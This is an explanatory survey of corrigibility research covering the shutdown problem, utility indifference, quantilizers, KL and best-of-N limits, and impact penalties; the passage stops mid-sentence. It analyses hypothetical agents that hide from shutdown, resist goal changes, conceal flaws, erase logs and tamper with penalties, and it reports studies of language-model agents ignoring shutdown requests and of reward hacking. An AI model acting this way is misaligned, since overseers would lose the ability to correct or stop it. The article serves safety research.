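# Low Impact, Mild Optimization and Quantilizers: Limiting an AI Agent So That It Can Be Corrected

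## What corrigibility asks for and why limiting an agent might help

An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when the people responsible for it try to correct it or shut it down, even though its own goals give it reason to resist. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the word this meaning. Its four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

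The direct approach to corrigibility is to write a goal under which the agent gains nothing by resisting correction. This has proved hard, and another line of research leaves the goal imperfect and limits the agent instead. Some of these methods limit how hard the agent searches for high-scoring actions. A quantilizer, for instance, picks at random from a set of good actions instead of always taking the best one. Other methods limit how much the agent changes the world, usually by subtracting a penalty from its reward. None of these methods specifies that the agent should obey a correction, so any help they give is indirect.

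### Why an agent would avoid its off switch

The standard worry is about a maximizer, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score. The score comes from a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, or from a reward function, which assigns a number at each step. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates the problem with the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron in Disney's *Fantasia*. The broom's score depends only on whether the cauldron is full, though Mickey presumably also cares about a dry floor. Its objective is therefore misspecified, meaning that it omits or distorts something its designer cares about.

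Even this modest-looking score has no natural stopping point. If the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, another bucket might still raise that probability slightly, because the cauldron could leak or "full" could mean a little above the brim. A broom that maximizes the score will therefore keep pouring as long as it has buckets to spare.

None of this would matter much if Mickey could stop the broom and fix the score. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot that shows why he might not be able to. The robot earns no reward once it is off. Suppose it predicts that the designers will shut it down unless it does something, and that it could prevent this by hiding in the factory. As an invented example, say 100 units of reward remain in the shift, there is an even chance that shutdown comes before the robot earns any of them, and hiding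 wastes 5 units' worth of working time. Staying in view is then worth 50 units on average, while hiding is worth 95. The robot would hide because that gives it more expected reward, even though nobody gave it a fear of death or a wish to survive.

For the same reason, an agent has an incentive to resist a change of goal. If it maximizes some function $U$ and its programmers want to replace $U$ with something better, the altered agent will produce less $U$, so the change is a loss when judged by $U$. The agent can even have an incentive to hide the flaw in $U$. Soares and colleagues argued that almost any utility function creates these incentives.

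Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes "almost any" because an agent may have several goals, possibly including respect for human preferences, and survival can serve one goal without serving the whole set on balance. The objection is fair and narrows the claim. The argument is strongest for an agent with a single score that leaves out what its operators want, which is the factory robot's situation and a common way for an objective to go wrong. Thorstad also sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes the condition more exact. Under some familiar assumptions about rational choice, the theorem applies to an agent that cares about outcomes and is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably act to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and it will act to cause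 a press if it prefers the reverse.

Today's language-model agents do not always stop when asked, even though they are not clean maximizers. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests partway through recorded tasks for seven current models and gave them a tool for checking that a request was genuine. Non-compliance ranged from 0.8% on one set of tasks to 3.6% on another. Some agents verified the request and carried on anyway, citing unfinished work.

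### The 2015 requirements

Soares and colleagues shrank the problem to a toy with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for ordinary work, $U_N$, which may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. They must combine the two into a single function that meets five requirements:

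- The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
- It has an incentive to build subsystems and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it maximizes $U_N$.

Their general definition of corrigibility covers more than the shutdown button. A corrigible agent also does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and if a safety measure breaks, the agent tends to repair it or at least tell them.

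The obvious way to combine the functions is to apply $U_N$ when nobody presses the button and $U_S$ when somebody does. The difficulty is deciding how much shutting down should be worth to the agent. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is one half, but the agent can change that chance to 10% or 90% by using effort that lowers the value of its work to 9. If shutting down is worth 4, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7 and making a press unlikely has an expected value of 8.5, so the agent works against its operators. If shutting down is worth 16, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 13 and making a press likely has an expected value of 15.3, so the agent provokes its own shutdown, possibly by doing something alarming. With these numbers, the agent has no incentive to manipulate the button only if shutting down is worth between 7.75 and 10.25,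 and that range narrows as manipulation takes less work.

Worse, the value of ordinary work moves around as the agent learns and acts, so a payoff that starts in the window need not stay there. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a variation on Armstrong's utility indifference, which adds a correction to the shutdown payoff for each possible first action $a_1$:

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

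The correction makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not someone presses the button. The agent shuts down after a press, and it will not give up any $U_N$ merely to make a press more or less likely. However, until the press, it plans exactly as if nobody will ever press the button.

This causes two problems. First, an agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site needs a little extra effort to make the machines halt on a shutdown command. That effort adds nothing to its score in a world without presses, so the agent skips it and the requirement about subsystems fails. Second, the agent can exploit the correction. Suppose a coin toss scores 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so that watching it has an expected score of 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, heads is the only outcome without a press, and the plan scores 10. The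 agent therefore builds the arm and causes its own shutdown whenever the coin lands tails.

Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they knew of met all five requirements. They also rejected adding penalties for behavior such as deception or blocking the button. An agent with something to gain from deceiving people will search for deceptions that the penalty's definition misses, and they thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". This objection applies to any method that restrains an agent without changing what it gains by resisting.

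The 2015 verdict is no longer true of the theory. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, scores each action as though the agent had refused any correction, then adds a small bonus for accepting it. This method meets every requirement except the one on successors, for which Hudson adds an extension. It does not strictly discourage the agent from blocking a correction when doing so would not lower its score, so the designers have to make sure that every way of blocking one does lower it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate scores in strict order of priority, with deference to the human first, low impact fourth and the task last. Low impact is therefore one part of this corrigible design, and other parts make the agent obedient. Nayebi proves exact obedience in a one-round off-switch game, then extends the result to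 longer horizons and to successors with a bound on the probability of failure. The designers still have to learn the five scores accurately.

### Mild optimization and low impact

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI researchers Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) use a distinction from the institute's 2014 agenda between value specification, which means writing down the right goal, and error tolerance, which means designing a system that avoids serious damage when the goal is somewhat wrong. Limiting an agent belongs mainly to error tolerance. Their own agenda treats impact measures, mild optimization, and removing incentives to deceive operators or resist shutdown as separate topics, but they hoped that progress on some would help with others. For example, keeping an agent's optimization mild would become much simpler if the agent had no incentive to modify itself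 or to hand its computation to outside machinery.

The best-known illustrations come from Yudkowsky's pages on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines asking a powerful AI to just paint all cars pink. Most of the difficulty is in the word "just", which rules out painting everything in sight in case some of it counts as a car, as well as making tiny self-replicating machines that keep multiplying after the last car is painted.

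Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. For example, an agent asked for one pink car paints one and stops. A simple threshold, such as accepting any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a pink car, does not ensure this. A plan that turns every reachable resource into pink cars also meets the threshold, and so does a plan to build a maximizer and give it the task. LessWrong's *Mild optimization*, originally an Arbital page, treats the plan to build a maximizer as the central problem. An agent that optimizes mildly must also not approve of building something that optimizes hard. Taylor and colleagues observed that many existing systems are mild only because they are weak. That kind of mildness disappears as the systems improve.

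Low-impact methods aim to limit side effects, meaning disruptions that the task does not require. In Yudkowsky's version of the cauldron story, the agent fills the cauldron with a self-replicating robot that goes on to flood inhabited areas. The designers could try to teach the agent everything that is bad, including floods, or they could have it avoid all needlessly large changes, in the hope that "big" is a much simpler idea than "bad". In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017, manuscript dated 2015), Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a definition that would keep even an AI with a simple or dangerous goal from changing the world extensively. Naiff and Goel, in *Low-impact agency* (2023), also describe the hope that low impact is an easier target than the full range of human values.

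Limiting an agent's impact is harder than it looks. In an example from LessWrong's page on low impact, an agent told to cure cancer with minimal impact might kill enough people to hold the world's death rate steady. Taylor and colleagues worried that an agent might build a house and then keep the owner from moving in, because someone living there would count as a change.

Impact penalties and mild optimization partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A maximizer with an impact penalty reduces the measured impact as far as it can, so it will tend to find any flaw in the measure. A mild optimizer is less likely to exploit such a flaw, but without an impact measure it may choose an easy plan that happens to be disastrous.

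Both could plausibly help with correction. Copying itself to another computer or misleading a programmer is an unusual way for an agent to fill a cauldron, so an agent that does not search for extreme plans may never find it. Disabling a switch also changes the world, so a penalty on changes might discourage it. Yudkowsky also connected low impact to the abort button. If someone presses the button while an AI is halfway through building nanomachines, the nanomachines have to stop as well. A sound measure of impact could be used to define an abortable plan, which the agent can convert into a low-impact plan fairly quickly at any moment. But all of this depends on the details of the search and the penalty, and the factory robot still scores higher by staying on.

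### Three questions to put to every method

A method that makes an agent quite harmless may not remove its incentive to resist correction. For example, a robot might paint one car with ordinary paint, ignore its off switch until the coat is finished, and then stop. Its impact is low and its optimization is mild, but it is not corrigible. Nayebi proved the general point in the off-switch game, where some policies leave people better off on average but violate the shutdown requirements, and others satisfy those requirements but leave people worse off.

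An agent can accept correction and still leave the world in a state where correction no longer helps. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because of an error in its reward function. Even if the designers fix the error at once and the robot accepts the fix, the equipment stays broken. An agent can also avoid such damage but resist correction. A penalty that counts only lost abilities gives the robot a reason to spare the equipment, which the corrected robot will need. But it does not penalize hiding from the designers, because a robot that escapes shutdown can do more than one that is off.

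Another test is whether a limit bounds the harm done if correction fails, since the button may be broken or people may not notice a problem in time. A robot that always stops when its button is pressed, and uses only pink paint that washes off with a hose, does well on incentives and on keeping correction useful. But if nobody stops it, it paints every car in the city, then the buses and the ambulances. The 2015 requirements give no protection here, since they have the agent maximize $U_N$, including any mistakes in it, for as long as nobody presses the button.

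## Quantilizers: limiting how hard an agent optimizes

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantilizer in 2016 for cases where the utility function is misspecified. The agent chooses at random among the actions the function ranks highest, with probabilities set by a base distribution, such as the actions a person in the same job would take. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

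### The algorithm

A $q$-quantilizer, where $q$ is a number between 0 and 1, chooses an action in four steps:

1. Take a base distribution $\gamma$, which gives each possible action a probability.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Go down the ranking until the combined probability of the actions reaches $q$, and discard the rest. If an action straddles the cut, keep only the part of its probability that fits.
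4. Draw one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to the probability each one kept.

If $q = 1$, the agent discards nothing and imitates the base distribution. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions with nonzero probability in the base distribution.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) is small enough to work by hand. A text generator has three possible outputs. It produces a good one 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed reward function scores them at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so a maximizer would always choose the bad output. A quantilizer with the same flawed scores would do this:

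| $q$ | Chance of the bad output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.800 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.400 |

A little optimization helps because the scores correctly rank the good output above the mediocre one. As $q$ shrinks further, the one error in the scores has a greater effect, until the quantilizer does exactly what the maximizer does.

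### The bound on hidden costs

The fourth step scales up the surviving probabilities by a factor of $1/q$. If $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of taking action $a$, then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

Now suppose each action has a hidden cost $c(a)$ that the utility function omits and that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

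The quantilizer's expected hidden harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, which is 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The designers do not need to know what the harm is for this bound to hold. A maximizer has no such bound, because it can put all its probability on an action that the base distribution almost never produces.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. A guarantee that holds for every possible cost must hold for a cost that falls on a single action, so no action's probability can exceed $\gamma(a)/q$. Under those caps, a quantilizer maximizes expected utility because it gives the top action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next action, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

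The bound applies directly to shutdown. Suppose the base distribution resists shutdown once in 10,000 decisions. A 0.01-quantilizer may then resist up to once in 100. This limit is derived from the formula, not from an experiment. The quantilizer reaches it if every way of resisting ranks in the top 1%, which is likely for an agent like the factory robot that earns nothing once it is off. It never resists if every way of resisting ranks below the top 1%. At $q = 0.0001$ the limit reaches 100%, so the bound no longer gives any protection. Even at a 1% chance per decision, the chance of resisting at least once in 100 independent decisions is about 63%.

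### Where the bound breaks

The proof covers one decision, but most agents make many. In Taylor's example, an agent plays two games, and in each it names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base distribution is uniform and $q$ is one eighth. If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both numbers always land between 0.875 and 1. The base distribution produces such a pair only one time in 64, so if all the hidden cost comes from those pairs, the agent incurs 64 times the base distribution's cost. If it quantilizes the two games as a single decision, it draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5 and incurs only 8 times the base distribution's cost. With ten separate decisions at $q = 0.1$, the worst case is a factor of ten billion.

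Quantilizing each decision separately keeps the $1/q$ bound if the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual decisions. Taylor gave a contrived example where it is not. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the resulting file as a program. Each trade is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, yet a particular sequence of trades would write and launch a dangerous AI. Independent quantilizing would not produce that sequence, but the example shows that checking decisions one at a time can miss a cost that depends on the whole sequence.

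Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which LessWrong lists among its posts on quantilization, handles part of this problem. It treats the agent as moving through a finite set of states, each with an unknown penalty, and compares how much time the agent spends in each state with how much a reference policy would. The agent maximizes

$$E_\pi[R] - \eta \,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

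Here $R$ is the reward, $Z_\pi(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$, with later steps weighted less, and $Z_\sigma(s)$ is the reference policy's share. The number $\eta$ sets how large the hidden penalties might be. Many small deviations can no longer add up unnoticed to a long stay in a bad state. Kosoy also proved that a computer can find the best policy efficiently. However, the penalties must still attach to individual states. The trading file would count only if the state recorded every past trade, which would make the number of states astronomical. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also studied quantilizing over many steps, and left open how an agent could adjust its threshold as it learns.

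Another problem arises even in a single decision. Ordinary human actions may have very large good and bad effects, through long chains of cause and effect, that roughly cancel out. Suppose the average action does 1,000 units of hidden harm and 1,000 units of hidden good. A 0.1-quantilizer could do 10,000 units of harm and no good without violating the bound, because the bound limits the harm but doesn't preserve the benefit.

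### Where the base distribution comes from

All of this assumes a trustworthy base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. But somebody has to supply the base distribution, estimate how bad it is and decide how much risk to accept. Lowering $q$ will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

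A quantilizer's base distribution has to make resistance to correction rare to begin with, which is why proposals usually start from human behavior. A uniform distribution over outcomes does not meet this requirement. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that, for most ways of assigning utilities to outcomes, quantilizers with a uniform base distribution tend to favor larger sets of options, and a robot that stays on usually has more options than one that is off.

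A very good model of human behavior might be almost certain what a person will do next, which leaves the quantilizer few alternatives to choose from. Designers could slightly vary the circumstances, such as the order in which the person sees the options, and collect the different choices that result. They could instead drop the human model and give low-impact actions more weight, but they would then need a sound measure of impact.

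Another objection is that a quantilizer might build a maximizer and hand it the job, and this risk also depends on the base distribution. Taylor replied that such delegation is bizarre by the standards of a sensible base distribution, so the quantilizer will rarely do it. If people build a maximizer in one decision out of a million, a 0.01-quantilizer does so in at most one out of 10,000. The reply works less well if those people are machine-learning engineers, since training agents to maximize a reward is part of their job. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too.

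Another objection is that a quantilizer is just a maximizer restricted to short plans. Suppose the possible actions are computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. The best 10-bit program then has a probability of roughly one in 1,000, so a quantilizer with $q$ around 0.001 does about as well as a maximizer limited to 10-bit programs. If a 10-bit program can be dangerous, so can the quantilizer. This is a good argument against that base distribution, but a human base distribution does not favor a plan merely because it is short. A short catastrophic plan can still be very improbable under it, because it can be something people almost never do.

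### Carey's tests

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the true reward into an explicit part, which the agent receives, and an implicit part, which it does not. The agent has human demonstrations whose average implicit reward is at least $-k$. If the implicit part can only subtract from the true reward, a quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected explicit reward minus $k/q$, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If instead implicit losses are limited but implicit gains are not, either pure imitation or pure maximizing has the best guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

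Carey then trained agents on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

| Task | Flawed reward | What the maximizer did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley to a finish line | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Hopper: make a simulated robot hop forward | Forward lean at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
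| Video Pinball: score without trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the flawed reward and trained a neural network to imitate the best ones. The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. But an agent that imitated all the demonstrations also avoided these failures. The quantilizers clearly beat that agent only in Hopper, at $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than it in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The methods section gives a range for $q$ of 0.125 to 0.5, which excludes 0.01, but the results chart shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

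In theory, Video Pinball should have been the best case, since it was the only task that met the condition for the guarantee. A shortage of data may partly explain the result, because the top 1% of 380 demonstrations is about four games, compared with 38 runs in Hopper. The guarantee also applies only to an exact quantilizer, and a network that imitates a handful of examples only approximates one.

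### Similar limits on language models

Language-model developers already use a method related to the quantilizer. They commonly train a model to score well with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, averaged over the trained model's outputs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) showed that the model collapses onto a narrow set of outputs without the penalty. The penalty makes training approximate a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

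A quantilizer caps the factor by which each output's probability can increase, whereas a KL limit caps only the average logarithm of that factor. If an output's probability rises from one in 100 million to one in 100, the output becomes a million times likelier, but this adds only about 0.13 to the divergence. A 0.01-quantilizer could not raise that probability above one in a million.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed the chi-squared divergence instead, which grows with the ratio itself and so penalizes such jumps much more heavily. They also applied the limit to the situations an agent reaches, not only to its individual actions. They tested this in a simulator of insulin dosing where the flawed reward put too much weight on the price of insulin. The starting policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and training with no limit lowered it to −599.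 A KL limit on individual actions gave −73.4, no better than the starting policy, because slightly low doses added up to dangerous glucose levels. This buildup of small errors is Taylor's repeated-decision problem in a realistic setting. A chi-squared limit on situations and actions together, a remedy that resembles Kosoy's, gave −47.6.

A more basic problem is that the starting model only predicts human behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proved that an ideal Bayesian predictor must assign some probability to things a person would never do, especially simple things in unfamiliar situations, and that an agent can exploit this while keeping its KL divergence from the predictor small. In the paper's experiment, the language model Mixtral played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student replied cheerfully. With a KL limit of 20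 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 10, the effect was weaker, but GPT-3.5 still preferred the original model's transcripts 85% of the time.

The argument also applies to quantilizers. If a person resists shutdown once in 10,000 decisions but an uncertain predictor estimates the rate at one in 100, a 0.01-quantilizer that uses the predictor could resist every time. Cohen and colleagues propose giving each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns it, and asking a human for help when the models disagree. Nobody yet knows how to compute this efficiently.

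Best-of-N sampling is even closer to quantilizing. A model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system can only return an answer that is among the N, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was in a single sample. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound on expected harm as a 0.01-quantilizer. Researchers have tested best-of-N far more than quantilizers, so its failures are useful evidence.

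*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that as N grows, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. In the harmful case, it rises and then falls because the top-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found this rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Marking down unusual answers let accuracy keep improving as N grew.

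The severity of this problem depends on which outputs have the most extreme scoring errors. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) varied the spread of the errors on unsafe outputs. With 8,192 candidates, the rate of unsafe selections was zero at a spread of 0.2, about 70% at 0.6 and nearly 100% at 1.0. When the errors on unsafe outputs were no more extreme than those on safe ones, the rate fell to zero by 32 candidates. Similarly, a quantilizer approaches its worst case only if the harmful actions are also the highest-ranked.

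Favoring high-scoring actions less strongly helps somewhat. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot-control model chose among 75 candidate actions using a scorer that either underestimated or overestimated how strongly the robot would respond. When the robot responded too weakly, always taking the top action gave 48.7% safe completions and 7.8% violations. Choosing at random with a preference for high scores gave 53.0% and 5.2%, but making that preference too weak lost most of the gain over not selecting at all.

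Nobody seems to have published an example of training a quantilizer since Carey. In a discussion of Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AIs to prefer safe gains to gambles, someone replying on the proposal's side said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. It is easier to build one without special training, by sampling many outputs from a language model and picking at random from the best few percent. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this takes a lot of compute and adds little, since a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more capable. That is true of the worst case, but the three-output example shows that a moderate $q$ can still be a good tradeoff.

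### What quantilizing does for correction

Quantilizing does not remove the incentive to resist. If staying on earns more reward, hiding from the designers still ranks near the top, and a smaller $q$ makes the agent more likely to hide. Any cooperation comes from the base distribution. People at work usually stop when a supervisor tells them to, which is promising, but humans have no close equivalent of an order to switch oneself off, and people do resist threats to their lives. A base distribution of human behavior could therefore contain more resistance than its designers expect.

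A quantilizer also takes no special care to keep later correction useful. It treats breaking a machine beyond repair like any other action, so how rarely it does such damage depends on the base distribution and $q$.

Quantilization is most useful for limiting harm when correction fails. For a single decision, the bound on expected harm holds even if the shutdown button is broken and nobody anticipated the particular harm. But an agent that nobody can stop keeps making decisions, and over many decisions the bound holds only if the agent quantilizes once over the whole plan or if we make strong assumptions about how the harm adds up.

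## Penalties for changing the world: low impact and relative reachability

A quantilizer limits how hard an agent searches. An impact penalty lets the agent search as hard as it can but subtracts points for changing the world. Armstrong and Levinstein gave the idea a general form:

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $u$ is the agent's score on its task, $R$ measures its impact on the world, and $\mu$ sets the weight of that impact. The task score has an upper limit that the agent can easily get close to, while the penalty has no limit. Suppose $u$ runs from 0 to 10, $\mu$ is 100, and doing nothing scores 0 and has no impact. The agent will then never choose a plan with an impact above 0.1, because the penalty would exceed any possible task score. The penalty also gives the broom from *Fantasia* a reason to stop. Once the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, another bucket can add at most 0.01 to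 its task score, so the bucket would lower its total even if it had an impact of only 0.0002.

### Comparison with a world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein chose as their baseline the world in which the AI never turns on. To make that a real possibility, they imagined sending the start signal through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of losing the signal. The AI compares what it predicts given that the signal arrives ($X$) with what it predicts given that the signal is lost ($\neg X$). It would also sit in a sealed box, so that people outside could not tell whether it was running and its existence alone would change nothing.

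Penalizing an AI for changing the world is difficult because every action changes something. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and then tips a very close election. The effect is huge, but it should not count because nobody could have predicted it. One proposed measure of impact therefore compares probabilities estimated in advance.

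Their first measure describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody has to measure these, since the AI only estimates them. If $V_w$ is the full list of values in a world $w$, then

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

Here is an invented example with only two variables, each with two possible values:

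| Dhaka pressure, Shanghai prices | AI off | Modest plan | Takeover of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, up | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| High, down | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Low, up | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Low, down | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The largest difference from the "AI off" column is 0.01 for the modest plan and 0.20 for the takeover. If the modest plan scores 8 on the task and the takeover scores 10, their totals with $\mu = 100$ are 7 and −10, so the agent chooses the modest plan.

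With this formula, adding variables can make the measure easier to evade, though Armstrong and Levinstein hoped for the opposite. Thirty more variables that behave like independent coin tosses would split every row of the table into about a billion smaller ones, and the takeover's $R$ would shrink from 0.20 to about 0.0000000002. An AI that fixed the values of nearly all the variables would still score close to 1, but one that affected only a few would receive almost no penalty. Summing the differences over all rows, instead of taking the largest, avoids this problem. Armstrong and Levinstein did allow for "softer" versions of the maximum.

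The choice of variables matters too. Naiff and Goel relay an example in which an AI calculates that its actions will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison.

Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures is based on how important it is to know that the AI is on. It takes a large set of utility functions, ideally including rough versions of everything people care about, and calculates how much each function's expected value changes between $X$ and $\neg X$. The penalty is the largest change in any of these functions, given any collection of other facts. This deals with the orbits, provided that the set includes human welfare and the functions share a sensible scale.

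They also proposed measuring whether anyone could detect the AI's influence later. An ideal investigator receives randomly chosen data about the world, perhaps 50 years on, and tries to determine whether the AI ever ran. $R$ is the smallest fraction of the data at which the investigator expects the evidence to favor one answer by more than ten to one. This fraction might be 0.1% for an AI that has changed the world greatly and 50% for one that has changed it little. As printed, $R$ is larger for the AI with less influence, so subtracting it would penalize that AI more. It has to enter with the opposite sign, for instance as $1 - R$.

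Rewarding this is worrying even with the sign corrected, because overseers depend on logs and other traces. An AI that scores higher for leaving no trace has a reason to erase them, and it would also prefer that nobody learn of its mistakes.

### Getting useful work out of a low-impact AI

A cure for cancer is supposed to change the world, so the penalty needs exceptions. One option is to exempt the AI's message, $O$, by comparing $P(V_w \mid X, O)$ with $P(V_w \mid \neg X, O)$. A backup system produces random messages if the AI is off, so that any message could have appeared by chance. The penalty then compares two worlds with the same message, so it covers only the AI's influence by other routes, and the message itself can still be very dangerous.

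The designers could instead exempt a sign of success from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and its owners later announce whether that stock beat all the others. A random pick would have a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. The AI raises that chance, but the world after its successful tip must resemble the world after a lucky random pick.

One of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate, and its objective counts only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser has no vertical coordinate and misses, so giving the correct answer has little impact. Bob calculates the vertical coordinate, and its objective counts only worlds in which Alice is off. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

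The trick fails if the AIs can see each other, because each must then act on an assumption it knows to be false. A worse problem is that a plan to do nothing if Bob is off and start a nuclear war if Bob is on also counts as low impact by Alice's standard. Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude artificial conditions like this one.

An alternative is to start with a very large $\mu$, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. This works in the example above, since the agent prefers the modest plan for any $\mu$ between about 11 and 800. But suppose people notice the modest plan and its impact is 0.17 instead of 0.01. Now the AI does nothing while $\mu$ is above 50 and takes over the economy as soon as it drops below 50, so no setting produces the modest plan. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this quite possible, because the mere news that an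 AI had acted might affect politics and research. Once an AI has incurred the penalty for being noticed, a much more drastic plan may add only a little to it.

They also admitted that an agent able to modify itself may drop the penalty. The agent calculates $R$ with its own probability estimates, so changing those estimates, or the data that feeds them, changes the penalty. An agent committed to low impact ought to protect the calculation, but they were not fully reassured by this argument. Naiff and Goel think an agent would be even more tempted to tamper with the penalty than with a reward signal, because misjudging its own impact also leaves it freer to pursue its goals in the real world.

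### Choosing a baseline

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind made the idea concrete enough to run. They separated an impact penalty into a baseline state $s'_t$ and a deviation measure $d$ that quantifies the difference between the actual state $s_t$ and the baseline. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus $\beta \cdot d(s_t; s'_t)$, where $\beta$ plays the same role as $\mu$. The agent should still break eggs when it needs to make an omelette, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but it should go around a vase even if walking through it would save a second.

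The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues showed that this baseline can lead to what they called interference. In their small simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt before the customer gets it.

Comparing the world with the state it would be in if the agent had never acted solves that problem, since the customer eats the sushi either way. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty, a behavior called offsetting.

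The stepwise baseline, from Turner and colleagues, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase, at the step when it moves it. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

### Relative reachability

An obvious deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues defined the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

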